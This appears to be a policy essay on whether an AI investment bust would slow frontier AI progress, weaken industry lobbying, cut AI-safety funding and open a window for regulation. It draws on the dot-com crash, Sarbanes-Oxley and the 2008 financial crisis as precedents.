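Customers now also fund a large part of frontier AI development. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. The company has other costs, and some customers would leave in a recession, but it would not have to shut down its models as soon as investors stopped funding it.

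The forum post *How long do AI companies have to achieve significant* estimates that if OpenAI and Anthropic each earned about $100 billion a year without large improvements in their models, each might be able to pay for about five gigawatts, at $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt. On the current trend, a single training system would need that much by 2028, so with revenue alone, frontier AI would continue to advance, but more slowly.

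Governments could also buy computing time or pay for research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute for a frontier training run costs about $500 million, and that it will cost $1–10 billion for the next generation. Many governments could afford one such run, especially if they used data centres that someone else had already built. But the final run uses perhaps only a tenth of a developer's research compute. Matching one leading developer's whole budget would cost tens of billions of dollars a year.

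Developers in other countries might not slow down at all. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that China could benefit in the long term from an American crash, and commenters on Ellen's post noted that large technology companies back many Chinese developers. In October 2026, open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed models in cyber capabilities by only six to seven months, and the best open-weight model came from a Chinese developer, Z.ai. If American developers stopped entirely, others could reach their level fairly soon. Going further would be harder, because they would have to make discoveries that they can now copy. An American investment bust might therefore shrink the American lead by more than it delayed AI worldwide.

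### AI that does part of the research

AI now does some work that human researchers would otherwise do. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had been doubling roughly every month by October 2026. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. A developer that had to lay off researchers might be able to use AI to do part of their work.

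Whether research effort could sustain progress after a fall in investment depends on how easily it can replace compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates this using what economists call the elasticity of substitution. A high value means that a developer with fewer chips can compensate with more research effort, and zero means that extra effort is useless without more chips. In the paper's main model, compute and research effort are strong substitutes. A second model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, gives an estimate of about zero. The available data are not enough to show which model is right.

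AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists this inference compute as a possible bottleneck, alongside human labour and the compute for experiments and training. A crash that made compute cheap would ease this bottleneck, and so would better software. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute therefore supported almost 1.8 times as much work by agents, and such gains could continue even if companies stopped buying chips.

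But Phil Trammell of Epoch AI has argued that millions of AI agents doing research would still have to divide a problem and combine their results. Some experiments also take time, no matter how many agents there are. AI agents' ability to do research is a good reason to expect less delay than the compute-dependent model gives, and that reason will become stronger each year. A crash in 2029 might slow progress much less than the same crash would have in 2025.

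### What extra time is worth

Extra time helps lawmakers only if they finish the rules before models with dangerous capabilities arrive. Suppose a dangerous capability is two years away and Congress needs three years to pass a law and bring it into force. With no crash, the rules come a year too late. If software efficiency grows 3-fold a year regardless of compute, flat spending delays the capability to 3.7 years from now, and the rules take effect eight months before it. If software efficiency grows 10-fold a year, the capability arrives after 2.9 years and the rules are still slightly late.

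If Congress passed no legislation, developers would reach the same capability later, under the same rules. The delay would still give safety researchers longer to study existing models, perhaps with cheaper compute, and give other organisations time to repair weaknesses that AI might exploit. Lost donations to safety groups would offset some of that benefit.

Developers could also make up much of the lost ground when investors returned. After two years of flat spending, training budgets would be about one-twelfth of what the old trend implied, but software and chips would have kept improving. If spending quickly returned to the old trend, capability would jump suddenly, limited mainly by how fast companies could build. Regulators could cope with that better if they had used the slump to hire experts and prepare tests, rather than taking it as a sign that AI no longer needed their attention.

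Meanwhile, existing capabilities would keep getting cheaper. If a model costs $500 million to train today, a developer could match it in two years for about $25 million, assuming software efficiency grows 3-fold a year and chips improve at their current rate. If software efficiency grew 10-fold a year instead, the cost would be little more than $2 million. Without new rules, a two-year pause at the frontier could end with many more groups able to build a model that only a few companies can build now.

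## Would a crash weaken the industry's lobbying?

A slump would give lawmakers time to write rules, but they would still have to resist the companies that opposed those rules. Ellen expects a crash to weaken the companies' lobbying, partly because they would be short of money, but that reason is probably wrong. Lobbying costs AI companies so little that even a severe crash would not force most of them to cut it. AI safety campaigners depend heavily on donors with AI shares, so a crash could shrink their budgets more than the companies' lobbying budgets.

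Money is only one source of an industry's influence. Lawmakers also listen to companies that bring jobs and investment to their districts, know more about a subject than officials do, have friends in the White House, or are popular with voters. A crash would damage some of these advantages much more than others.

### Lobbying budgets

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for work on AI in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI that year, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Many of them presumably worked for businesses that use AI or fear it, so neither figure measures AI companies' own spending.

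Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) provides a better measure. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, found that 11 large technology companies and their trade associations spent $41.8 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, 10% more than a year earlier. The table compares six companies' lobbying spending with their planned capital spending or, for companies that mainly sell chips or models, their revenue.

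| Company | Lobbying, April–June 2026 | Compared with | Lobbying per $1 million of that figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $6 million | Planned capital spending, $35 billion a quarter | $170 |
| Alphabet | $5.3 million | Planned capital spending, $50 billion a quarter | $110 |
| Microsoft | $3 million | Planned capital spending, $42.5 billion a quarter | $70 |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | Revenue at the May 2026 rate, $11.8 billion a quarter | $170 |
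| Nvidia | $1.25 million | Latest quarterly revenue, $115.8 billion | $11 |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | Average revenue in 2025, $3.3 billion a quarter | $370 |

*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent another $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company. At its planned rate of capital spending, Meta spends that much in about 22 minutes. Federal disclosures leave out state lobbying, advertising and grants to research groups. But even if the true totals were ten times the disclosed ones, none of the six companies would be spending more than 0.4% of the sum in the table's third column.

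Halving its capital spending would save Meta nearly 3,000 times as much as dismissing all its federal lobbyists. A crash would also give it more reason to keep them, since a loan guarantee or a limit on liability is worth most to a company in trouble. AI companies already respond to political danger by spending more on lobbying. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier, as public criticism grew and Congress considered new bills.

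Banks went through a much worse crisis in 2008 and kept lobbying. OpenSecrets, which compiles disclosure reports, puts federal lobbying by finance, insurance and property companies at about $450 million in 2008 and about $470 million in each of the next two years, while Congress debated and passed the Dodd-Frank Act. These totals include insurers' lobbying on health care, so they overstate the effort against financial reform. But some of the largest banks raised their spending too. JPMorgan Chase went from about $5 million in 2008 to more than $7 million in 2010, and Goldman Sachs from about $2.8 million in 2009 to $4.6 million in 2010.

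The companies that stopped lobbying were ones the government had rescued. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy and guarantee home loans, had been among the biggest lobbyists in Washington. Their regulator ended their lobbying when it took control of them in September 2008. The insurer AIG suspended its lobbying soon after its bailout. A government that rescued an AI developer could demand the same, and that demand would probably reduce lobbying more than the crash itself.

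### Campaign money

AI companies' owners and executives also pay for election campaigns, mostly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies and a few wealthy individuals gave more than $180 million before the 2026 midterms to super PACs and groups that hide their donors.

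AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by 6 November, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). Groups that favour AI safety or a populist crackdown spent $44.4 million of this, and groups on the industry's side spent $27.9 million. A tracker run by the writer Molly White puts the total at $79 million. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which is closer to the truth for lobbying than for campaign spending.

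The main network on the industry's side, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The network started with about $100 million and had just over $20 million left after the election (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). It received no new donations in the third quarter (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

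A crash would threaten this campaign money more than lobbying budgets, because the money comes from a few people with large stakes in technology companies. But the donors had stopped giving while those stakes were still worth a great deal, so disappointing results are a more likely reason than lost wealth. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that most of the money from AI and cryptocurrency groups in competitive races backed losing candidates. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

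### Jobs, expertise and access

An investment bust would do more harm to the influence companies get from building things. A company that has cancelled a data centre can no longer offer a member of Congress the construction work and tax revenue. But it can warn that a new rule would lead it to cancel the next one, and construction workers who had lost their jobs might support the company. This threat works best where a project is half finished, since a running data centre employs few people and many places did not want one to begin with.

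Developers would keep most of the influence that comes from their expertise. They know how they trained their models and what went wrong in testing, and officials need that knowledge to write workable rules. But developers would lose some of this advantage if governments hired the researchers they laid off. Few agencies could compete with developers' pay during the boom, so a slump might be the best time to staff an AI regulator, provided that Congress had already given it a budget.

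The industry's access to government depends more on who is in power than on share prices. Issue One reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Andreessen all have roles in the Trump administration's policymaking. The White House announced Zuckerberg's seat on its AI advisory council hours after juries in two states had found Meta negligent over harm to children. A company that can keep its access after such verdicts can probably keep it after a fall in its share price. With or without a crash, these ties to the administration will count for less after January 2027 in a Congress that Democrats control.

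A crash could destroy the industry's good reputation with the public more easily than any of its other advantages, but the industry had already lost most of that reputation by the autumn of 2026.

### Quiet politics

Congress passed Dodd-Frank in 2010 even though the banks had money, experts and access. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, offers an explanation. The book studies how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan made rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another whose managers oppose the sale. Few voters followed the subject, and managers of large companies usually got the rules they wanted. Politicians and journalists deferred to the managers' knowledge, and much of the rule-making happened in committees where managers had seats.

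Executive pay was a noisier issue. Many voters cared about it, so politicians could gain support by opposing business, and expert knowledge counted for less. In Culpepper's account, then, business is strongest when the public is paying little attention, and lobbyists with the same budget can win on a quiet issue but lose on a noisy one. The accounting industry lost influence in this way after the fraud at the energy company Enron.

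If Culpepper is right, a crash would help Ellen even if AI companies did not run out of money, because it would make voters pay attention. A senator who had ignored AI might then find that opposing the companies won votes. But voters were already paying attention to AI before any crash. A few days before the vote, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. Observers thought the groups had pulled back because voters were so angry about data centres and the threat to jobs. A crash would therefore add less attention than the 2008 crisis did, because few voters had thought much about mortgage-backed securities before that crisis.

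The new attention might also go to financial rules instead of frontier AI. Few voters would follow a debate about which tests a model must pass before a developer uses it internally. Congress might, for example, require outside tests for "high-risk" models but leave an agency to define the term a year or two later, with advice from experts who mostly work for developers. By then, public attention would have faded, but the industry would still have its lobbying budgets.

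Supporters of frontier AI rules can reduce this danger by getting the details written into the law itself. Congress could set a compute threshold above which tests are required, and keep it in force until the agency adopts a better one. Any delay would then leave the strict rule in place. But Congress might choose a poor threshold and would be slow to correct it.

Quiet politics has also helped the safety side. Much of its early progress came from specialists who explained technical risks to officials in private, before most voters had an opinion. In a noisy debate, these specialists would have more support for regulation in general but less say over its content.

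### Fewer and larger companies

A crash would not hit all AI companies equally. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns that a bust like the railroad busts could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The writer Grace Blakeley (2026) argues in *When the AI Bubble Bursts, Big Tech Will Be Scarier Than Ever* that big technology companies are organised enough to benefit from this concentration of power, and that their opponents will have to organise too.

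The railroads are a good precedent for consolidation. They went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896 (Fortune, 2026). After the panic of 1873, J.P. Morgan and others reorganised bankrupt lines, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track, as Kshirsagar describes. The busts did not end the railroads' political power. A guest interviewed by the journalist Derek Thompson credits railroad companies with creating modern political lobbying in these decades. Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act in 1887, but the law did not effectively restrain the railroads until nearly 20 years later.

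Kshirsagar expects only Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta to have enough cash to keep replacing their chips after a bust. That prediction is less safe now that heavy spending has used up so much of their free cash flow. They could buy a failing developer with shares instead, but the bust would lower the value of those too.

Whether fewer companies would lobby more effectively depends on what limits their lobbying now. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups organise badly because each member hopes the others will pay. Suppose a rule would cost an industry $1 billion and defeating it would take $150 million of lobbying. If the industry had ten equal companies, each would save $100 million, so none would pay for the whole campaign alone. If it had four, each would save $250 million, so any of them would pay for it alone.

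In AI this effect is probably small, because one large company can already afford a major lobbying campaign. Consolidation would matter more by removing disagreement among the companies, some of which favour more oversight. A senator who hears from OpenAI that a safety test is impossible can currently ask Anthropic, which might say that it already runs one. If a hyperscaler bought Anthropic, Anthropic's staff might have to support the new owner's position.

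Larger companies are also easier political targets. Congress passed the Sherman Act of 1890, the first federal law against monopolies, largely because of the railroads. It passed a law breaking up utility companies in 1935, three years after Samuel Insull's electricity empire collapsed. Both laws changed the structure of markets, so they are better evidence that a crash could lead to antitrust rules for AI than to safety tests. Regulators could still act before a new law passed if a hyperscaler tried to buy a failing developer. Antitrust officials could challenge the deal or negotiate conditions, although these would normally concern competition rather than safety.

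### Money for AI safety

Much of the money for AI safety work comes from the technology industry. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, began as Open Philanthropy, which Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna set up to give away a fortune Moskovitz made at Facebook. Anthropic's employees have said they will give away billions more, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Buyers reportedly struggle to find employees willing to sell their shares, because many employees think the company is worth more than its valuation. The employees' future donations therefore depend on Anthropic's share price.

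After the crypto exchange FTX collapsed, charities had to return grants they had already received. Money from legitimately earned Anthropic shares would not carry that risk, but a crash could still shrink donations that charities were waiting for.

Some donors hold AI shares so that, if AI advances quickly and the shares rise, they will have more to spend on making it safe, a strategy called mission hedging. It works well if the need for money rises and falls with AI's progress. A forum post, *Does EA’s funding base have the wrong correlation structure?*, argues that the need is greatest when AI development goes badly, which is also when the shares may collapse. Safety would need less money if the shares collapsed because AI had disappointed, but not if they collapsed for some other reason. If a crash does open a policy window, mission hedging leaves advocates with the least money when they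 could use it best.

A crash could cut the safety and populist groups' political spending by a larger percentage than the industry's. As a rough calculation, suppose donors on both sides keep 80% of their wealth in AI shares, always donate the same proportion of their wealth, and see those shares fall by half. Their donations would fall by 40%. At the level of the 2026 midterms, the industry's super PACs would have $16.7 million instead of $27.9 million, and the safety and populist groups would have $26.6 million instead of $44.4 million. But if the companies in Issue One's count kept spending $41.8 million on half a year's lobbying, the industry's combined total would fall by only 16%, from $69.7 million to $58.5 million.

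The calculation probably overstates the difference. It leaves out lobbying by safety groups, counts Anthropic's lobbying as the industry's, and assumes that populist groups rely on AI wealth as much as the others do. Unions and environmental groups, which Ellen hopes to recruit, get much of their money from members and would lose less in a crash confined to AI. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size, because companies pay the industry's lobbyists from their own budgets, while the safety side's campaigns depend more on donations.

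The safety side also depends, unusually, on one of the companies it wants to regulate. Anthropic is a significant backer of Public First, the main rival to Leading the Future, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. Sledge reports that the company has also given millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that none of the money goes to elections. If Anthropic ran short of cash, it could cut these payments far more easily than its spending on compute. It might also become less willing to accept rules that delayed a product it needed to sell.

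Donors could avoid much of this loss by selling some AI shares before a crash and keeping the proceeds in cash or government bonds, though they would give up some gains if the boom continued. They would also need to decide who could spend the money, since US law limits how much lobbying an ordinary charity may do. A reserve for a policy window would have to include money for advocacy groups that can lobby freely, and donors cannot deduct gifts to these groups from their taxes.

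## What US lawmakers and regulators did after the dot-com crash

The policy window after the dot-com crash took more than two years to open. Share prices began to fall in March 2000, but Congress passed no major reform until July 2002, after two huge accounting frauds. That law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, dealt with company accounts and did not regulate the internet. In the same period, Congress and federal regulators loosened rules on derivatives and broadband networks.

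### Falling prices, then fraud

| Date | Event | Full months since the Nasdaq's peak |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2000 | The Nasdaq peaks | 0 |
| November 2000 | Accounting firms avoid a full ban on consulting for companies they audit | 8 |
| December 2000 | Congress loosens derivatives rules | 9 |
| 2 December 2001 | The energy company Enron files for bankruptcy | 20 |
| 24 April 2002 | The House passes a mild accounting bill, 334–90 | 25 |
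| 25 June 2002 | The telephone company WorldCom admits overstating its earnings by $3.8 billion | 27 |
| 15 July 2002 | The Senate passes a stricter bill, 97–0 | 28 |
| 25 July 2002 | The final Act passes, 423–3 in the House and 99–0 in the Senate | 28 |
| 9 October 2002 | The Nasdaq reaches its low, nearly 80% below the peak | 30 |

At first, falling stock prices barely changed what Americans thought of big companies. In Gallup polls collected in Roberta Romano's *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), 29% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in big business in June 2000. A year later, when the Nasdaq had lost more than half its value, the figure was 28%. It fell to 20% by June 2002, after Enron's collapse.

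Enron had hidden debts and losses in separate legal entities, some of which it had backed with its own shares. When its share price fell in 2001, those entities could no longer cover their losses, and Enron had to correct its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work.

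The Enron scandal prompted dozens of congressional hearings but no strong law at first. After one day of debate, the Republican majority in the House passed a bill that left the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, to design a new overseer for auditors. Democrats, who controlled the Senate by one vote, wanted a stricter bill. Paul Sarbanes, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, needed until 18 June to get one through the committee, where Republicans had proposed more than 100 amendments. Even then, the Senate's leaders expected to vote only after the August break, and opponents thought interest in Enron had faded.

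A week later, WorldCom revealed that it had recorded running costs as investments. A company can spread the cost of an investment over many years, so WorldCom's current profits had looked much higher than they were. The Senate brought its vote forward to July, and Republicans who preferred the House bill gave way. Phil Gramm, the committee's senior Republican, said, "It's hard to argue logic in a feeding frenzy." Romano reports that 77% of the business stories on the main networks' evening news in the first seven months of 2002 were about corporate scandals, up from 11% a year earlier.

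Fraud therefore explains the timing better than falling prices do, but the two are hard to separate. The S&P 500 index of large US companies lost more than a third of its value in the year to July 2002, and several senators gave the market's fall as a reason to act. Congress was also four months from an election. The same frauds might have caused less anger in a boom, when fewer voters would have just lost part of their pensions. They might also have stayed hidden for longer, since Enron's scheme depended on a high share price. A steep fall without similar revelations of fraud can leave the rules largely unchanged. After the crash of October 1987, the SEC asked for power over financial derivatives and did not get it.

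### How the accounting firms lost their influence

The accounting industry had won a similar fight during the first months of the crash. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC under President Clinton, wanted to stop firms from selling consulting to companies they audited. An auditor who challenged a client's accounts might lose the consulting work, which was often worth more than the audit. But members of Congress from both parties supported the firms. In November 2000, with little time left in office, Levitt accepted a compromise that banned some services and made companies disclose what they paid for the rest. It still let auditors design clients' financial computer systems and do the clients' internal audits.

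Andersen's collapse destroyed the accounting industry's reputation for policing itself. Its staff had shredded Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Andersen had also audited WorldCom. According to a trade newspaper that Romano cites, the industry's lobbying "effectively stopped the day WorldCom hit".

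Levitt and his former chief accountant at the SEC, Lynn Turner, advised the Democrats who wrote the stricter bills. The final Act banned the two services that the firms had protected in 2000. Romano points out that this is close to Kingdon's account of a policy window.

The firms also had less to lose by then. In *SOX after Ten Years*, a review of research on the Act, Coates and Srinivasan (2014) note that four of the five largest had separated from their consulting businesses in 2000 and 2001. Other companies did not unite to defend them. The Business Roundtable, which represents large corporations, supported the Senate bill, perhaps to distance its members from the scandals. The US Chamber of Commerce opposed it because most of its members are small companies, which would find it relatively expensive.

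Congress treated technology companies better than auditors. Many technology companies paid staff partly in stock options, which give employees the right to buy shares at a fixed price, and did not count the options as an expense. Sarbanes's first draft would have required companies to do so, but he removed the provision to keep the votes of fellow Democrats, and the Senate's leaders kept a similar amendment off the floor. The main law that followed the dot-com crash therefore left out a reform that would have affected technology companies more than most. In 2004 the private body that sets US accounting standards required companies to count options as an expense anyway.

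### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required

The Act had four main parts:

- A new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board would register, inspect and discipline the firms that audit companies listed on US markets. Only two of its five members may be accountants.
- Auditors could no longer sell many kinds of consulting to companies they audited, and the partner in charge of an audit had to change every five years. A committee of directors with no other financial ties to the company would hire the auditor.
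- Chief executives and chief financial officers had to certify their companies' accounts personally. Those who knowingly signed false ones could go to prison.
- Companies had to report on their internal controls, the procedures that prevent theft and false records, and an auditor had to check the report.

John Coates, a Harvard law professor and former SEC official, told a House committee that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act was "a disclosure law" (*Testimony of John C. Coates IV*, 2025). A company could keep weak controls if it told investors about them. It then had to decide whether better controls would cost less than investors' reaction to the weak ones. The Act banned a few things directly, such as most company loans to executives, but it did not limit what an internet company could build or sell. It largely did not apply to companies that did not sell shares or bonds to the public.

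Disclosure is a suitable remedy for accounting fraud because investors lose money when accounts are false, so they have good reason to read the reports and sell their shares. A similar law for AI could make the head of a company certify the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities, with outside auditors to check them. But if a model helped someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims would not be shareholders. Investors might even welcome a risky release that promised high revenue. The disclosures would do little unless they went to a regulator with the power to delay a model's release.

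### Rules that became looser

President Clinton signed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act in December 2000, when the Nasdaq had already fallen by more than half. The law dealt with derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as oil or a loan. It exempted most privately traded derivatives between large financial companies from oversight by the SEC and the federal futures regulator. It also exempted much electronic trading of energy contracts from oversight, which helped Enron.

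The crash probably had no influence on this law. A group of senior financial officials had recommended the main exemption in November 1999, four months before the Nasdaq peaked. The House passed an early version in October 2000 by 377 votes to 4, and Congress later attached the final version to a large spending bill. The episode still shows that a crash does not necessarily stop deregulation, because lawmakers carried on with a plan made during the boom.

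Telecoms is a better example of a downturn that helped an industry. By July 2002, many of the companies that had laid too much fibre in the 1990s were failing. That month Michael Powell, chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), told senators that the sector had lost about $2 trillion of market value in two years. He wanted action against fraud, but also saw investment in broadband as part of the recovery.

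A law of 1996 had required the established local phone companies to lease parts of their networks to competitors at regulated prices. The phone companies argued that they had little reason to build new lines if competitors could use them cheaply. The FCC removed many of these duties in stages:

- In 2003 it decided that phone companies would not have to share most new fibre lines to homes. It also began to phase out a rule that let competitors sell broadband over part of an existing copper line.
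- In 2004 it extended the exemption to fibre that stopped a short distance from the home.
- In 2005 it let phone companies stop selling broadband capacity to independent internet providers, after a year's notice.

The FCC had other reasons too. The 1996 law required it to encourage investment in advanced networks. A federal appeals court had rejected some of the sharing rules in May 2002, partly because the FCC had ignored competition from cable companies, which did not have the same duties. Republicans, who generally preferred lighter regulation, had held a majority on the commission since 2001. By 2005 the worst of the telecom crash was over. The crash made the case for investment more urgent, but the FCC might well have removed most of these duties without it.

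The stricter accounting rules and the looser telecom rules were compatible, because lawmakers wanted companies to report their profits honestly and the FCC wanted them to build networks. The FCC needed only a majority of its five commissioners for each decision, whereas the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had to pass both houses of Congress. After an AI crash, Congress could similarly tighten disclosure rules for data-centre debts while agencies loosened rules that slowed construction, but neither change would require developers to test their models.

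### Romano's criticism of the Act

Romano thinks the Act shows how badly Congress legislates in a crisis. The Senate debated the bill for only a week, after ten Banking Committee hearings that included no witnesses from business groups. Senators added the ban on loans to executives without debate, three days after President George W. Bush criticised such loans in a speech.

Romano also argues that Congress ignored research on whether its remedies would work. Of 16 studies of audit committees, ten found no benefit from requiring every member to be independent, and one had mixed results. Five found a benefit, but Romano considers three of those unreliable. Most studies of consulting found that it did not make audits worse. Small companies would pay the most relative to their size. In one survey, companies with revenue below $25 million expected to spend about $222,000 each on outside help with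 the new controls, or at least 0.9% of revenue. Those with revenue above $5 billion expected to spend $2.9 million, or less than 0.06%. However, only ten small companies answered the survey.

Romano wanted companies to be able to opt out of these requirements, and Congress to review any emergency law after a few years. She mainly criticized the rules on how companies run themselves, not the oversight board, which was probably the Act's most important creation.

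Her critics accept part of this. In *Criticizing the Critics*, Brown (2006) concedes that Congress drafted the Act unevenly and did not examine it in the usual way, but says it seems to have improved how companies are run. Coates and Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies and could not say whether the benefits exceeded the costs. Financial reports seemed to have become more reliable, but researchers could not show that the Act was responsible. Companies themselves viewed the Act fairly favourably. Coates cites a 2013 survey in which 80% of companies thought that auditors' checks had improved their controls.

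The oversight board also corrected one of the costliest mistakes, its first standard for checking internal controls, which made auditors do a great deal of detailed work. In 2007 the board let auditors concentrate on the largest risks, and most companies in an SEC survey said their costs had fallen by at least a quarter. A specialist board could update tests for AI models in the same way, although the industry could also press it to weaken them.

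Scholars also disagree about whether rules made in a crisis last. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, Romano later described a "one-way regulatory ratchet", in which each crisis adds rules and Congress seldom removes them. The law professor John Coffee instead argues in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012) that regulation follows a cycle, in which reformers win a law, regulators implement it half-heartedly, and legislators gradually weaken it.

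The Act's history partly supports both. An essay from the Hoover Institution (2003) described the SEC as in disarray, the new board as leaderless and Michael Oxley, the House sponsor, as having second thoughts. Congress later exempted small companies permanently from the auditor's check on internal controls, and many newly listed ones for up to five years. But the main institutions survived, and in 2024 the board inspected more than 230 audit firms. The board had a secure income because Congress let it charge fees to listed companies and auditors, so it didn't have to ask for money every year. If an AI regulator were funded the same way, its budget would be harder to cut once a crisis had passed.

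### What an AI crash would need to have in common

If this precedent holds, a crash would probably produce rules on frontier models only if it exposed wrongdoing involving the models themselves. If a developer had told investors that a model passed safety tests it had failed, or an outside tester had softened its findings to keep a consulting contract, Congress would have an obvious reason to regulate testing, just as Enron gave it a reason to regulate auditing. If companies had instead overstated the value of their chips or hidden their debts, accounting rules would be the natural response. That kind of scandal is easier to imagine. Ramzanali notes that some of the separate legal entities behind today's data centres are special-purpose vehicles, which Enron also used, though they are legal and common.

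A scandal can also help an unrelated bill. In March 2002 Congress passed a campaign finance law that had been stuck before Enron collapsed. Romano notes that Enron's political donations had not caused its failure. But the company had been a large donor, so voters could easily see a connection, and the law's supporters had spent years building a majority. A frontier AI bill could benefit in the same way if it already had nearly enough votes, but this would be less likely for a bill that few members of Congress had read.

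Timing would also matter. The Senate committee had approved Sarbanes's bill seven days before WorldCom's announcement, and every House seat was up for election that November. If WorldCom had disclosed its fraud a year earlier, the Senate would have had no bill ready to pass. After the 2026 midterms, the next federal elections are in November 2028, so a scandal in early 2027 would have to hold the public's attention for much longer to still matter to voters. Public attention to the Enron scandal had begun to fade within about six months, and it took a second fraud, WorldCom's, to revive it.

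Frontier AI rules might attract less opposition from other businesses than the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did. The Act applied to thousands of listed companies, while a rule for the most capable models would directly affect only a few developers. Banks and manufacturers that use those models might even want them tested independently. But they might side with the developers if they expected the rule to raise prices or delay better products.

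Even if all of this went well, the rules could take effect too late. Large companies did not have to include the auditor's check on internal controls in their annual reports until November 2004, more than four and a half years after the Nasdaq's peak. If an AI crash stopped spending from growing, a dangerous capability that had been two years away would probably still arrive in less than four and a half years, unless software progress also depends heavily on compute.

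## What US lawmakers did after the 2008 financial crisis

Congress responded to the 2008 financial crisis with a quick rescue, but the main reform took almost two years longer. On 3 October 2008, 18 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, Congress authorised $700 billion to support the financial system. President Obama signed the main reform, the Dodd-Frank Act, on 21 July 2010. By then most of the largest banks had repaid the government, so it could no longer require them to accept new rules as a condition of its help.

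### The bank rescue

The House first rejected the rescue on 29 September, by 228 to 205. PBS News Hour's *House Rejects $700 Billion Bailout; Stocks Plummet* (2008) reports that more than two-thirds of Republicans and 40% of Democrats opposed it. The Dow Jones index fell 778 points that day, almost 7%, according to ThinkAdvisor's *House Rejects Bailout Bill* (2008). Two days later the Senate passed a version with added tax breaks and disaster aid for the Midwest, by 74 to 25, and the House accepted it on 3 October, by 263 to 171. Falling share prices had changed Congress's mind within a week, but the law gave the banks money and changed almost nothing about how they lent or traded.

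The Treasury spent most of the money on shares in financial companies. Under the standard terms, which the law firm Willkie (2008) summarised, a bank could sell the government preferred shares worth up to 3% of its risk-weighted assets, with a limit of $25 billion. The bank would pay a dividend of 5% a year for five years and 9% after that, which gave it a reason to buy the shares back. The Treasury also received warrants, which let it buy ordinary shares worth 15% of its investment at a fixed price. On a $10 billion investment, the government would get $500 million a year for the first five years and the right to buy $1.5 billion of ordinary shares.

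In September 2008, Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, invested $5 billion in Goldman Sachs in return for a 10% dividend and warrants to buy another $5 billion of stock. The Treasury then offered banks much easier terms, partly because it wanted healthy banks to take part so that accepting government money would not mark a bank as weak. It limited executives' pay and restricted dividend increases, but did not require banks to lend more or give up any risky business.

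The Congressional Budget Office (2024) found that the government paid out $313 billion to support financial institutions and made a net gain of $9 billion on that support. The programme as a whole cost $31 billion, mainly because the government gave away a similar sum to help homeowners avoid foreclosure. The rescue was not popular, despite the gain on financial institutions.

### How the Dodd-Frank Act passed

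The Obama administration published its plan in June 2009, and the House passed a bill that December. In January 2010, Republican Scott Brown won a special election in Massachusetts, which left Senate Democrats one vote short of the 60 they needed to end debate. The bill was still stuck in April, when the SEC sued Goldman Sachs for misleading investors about a mortgage security. Senate Republicans stopped blocking debate within two weeks. The lawsuit was probably not the only reason, but as with WorldCom in 2002, lawmakers already had a bill ready when the accusation of fraud came.

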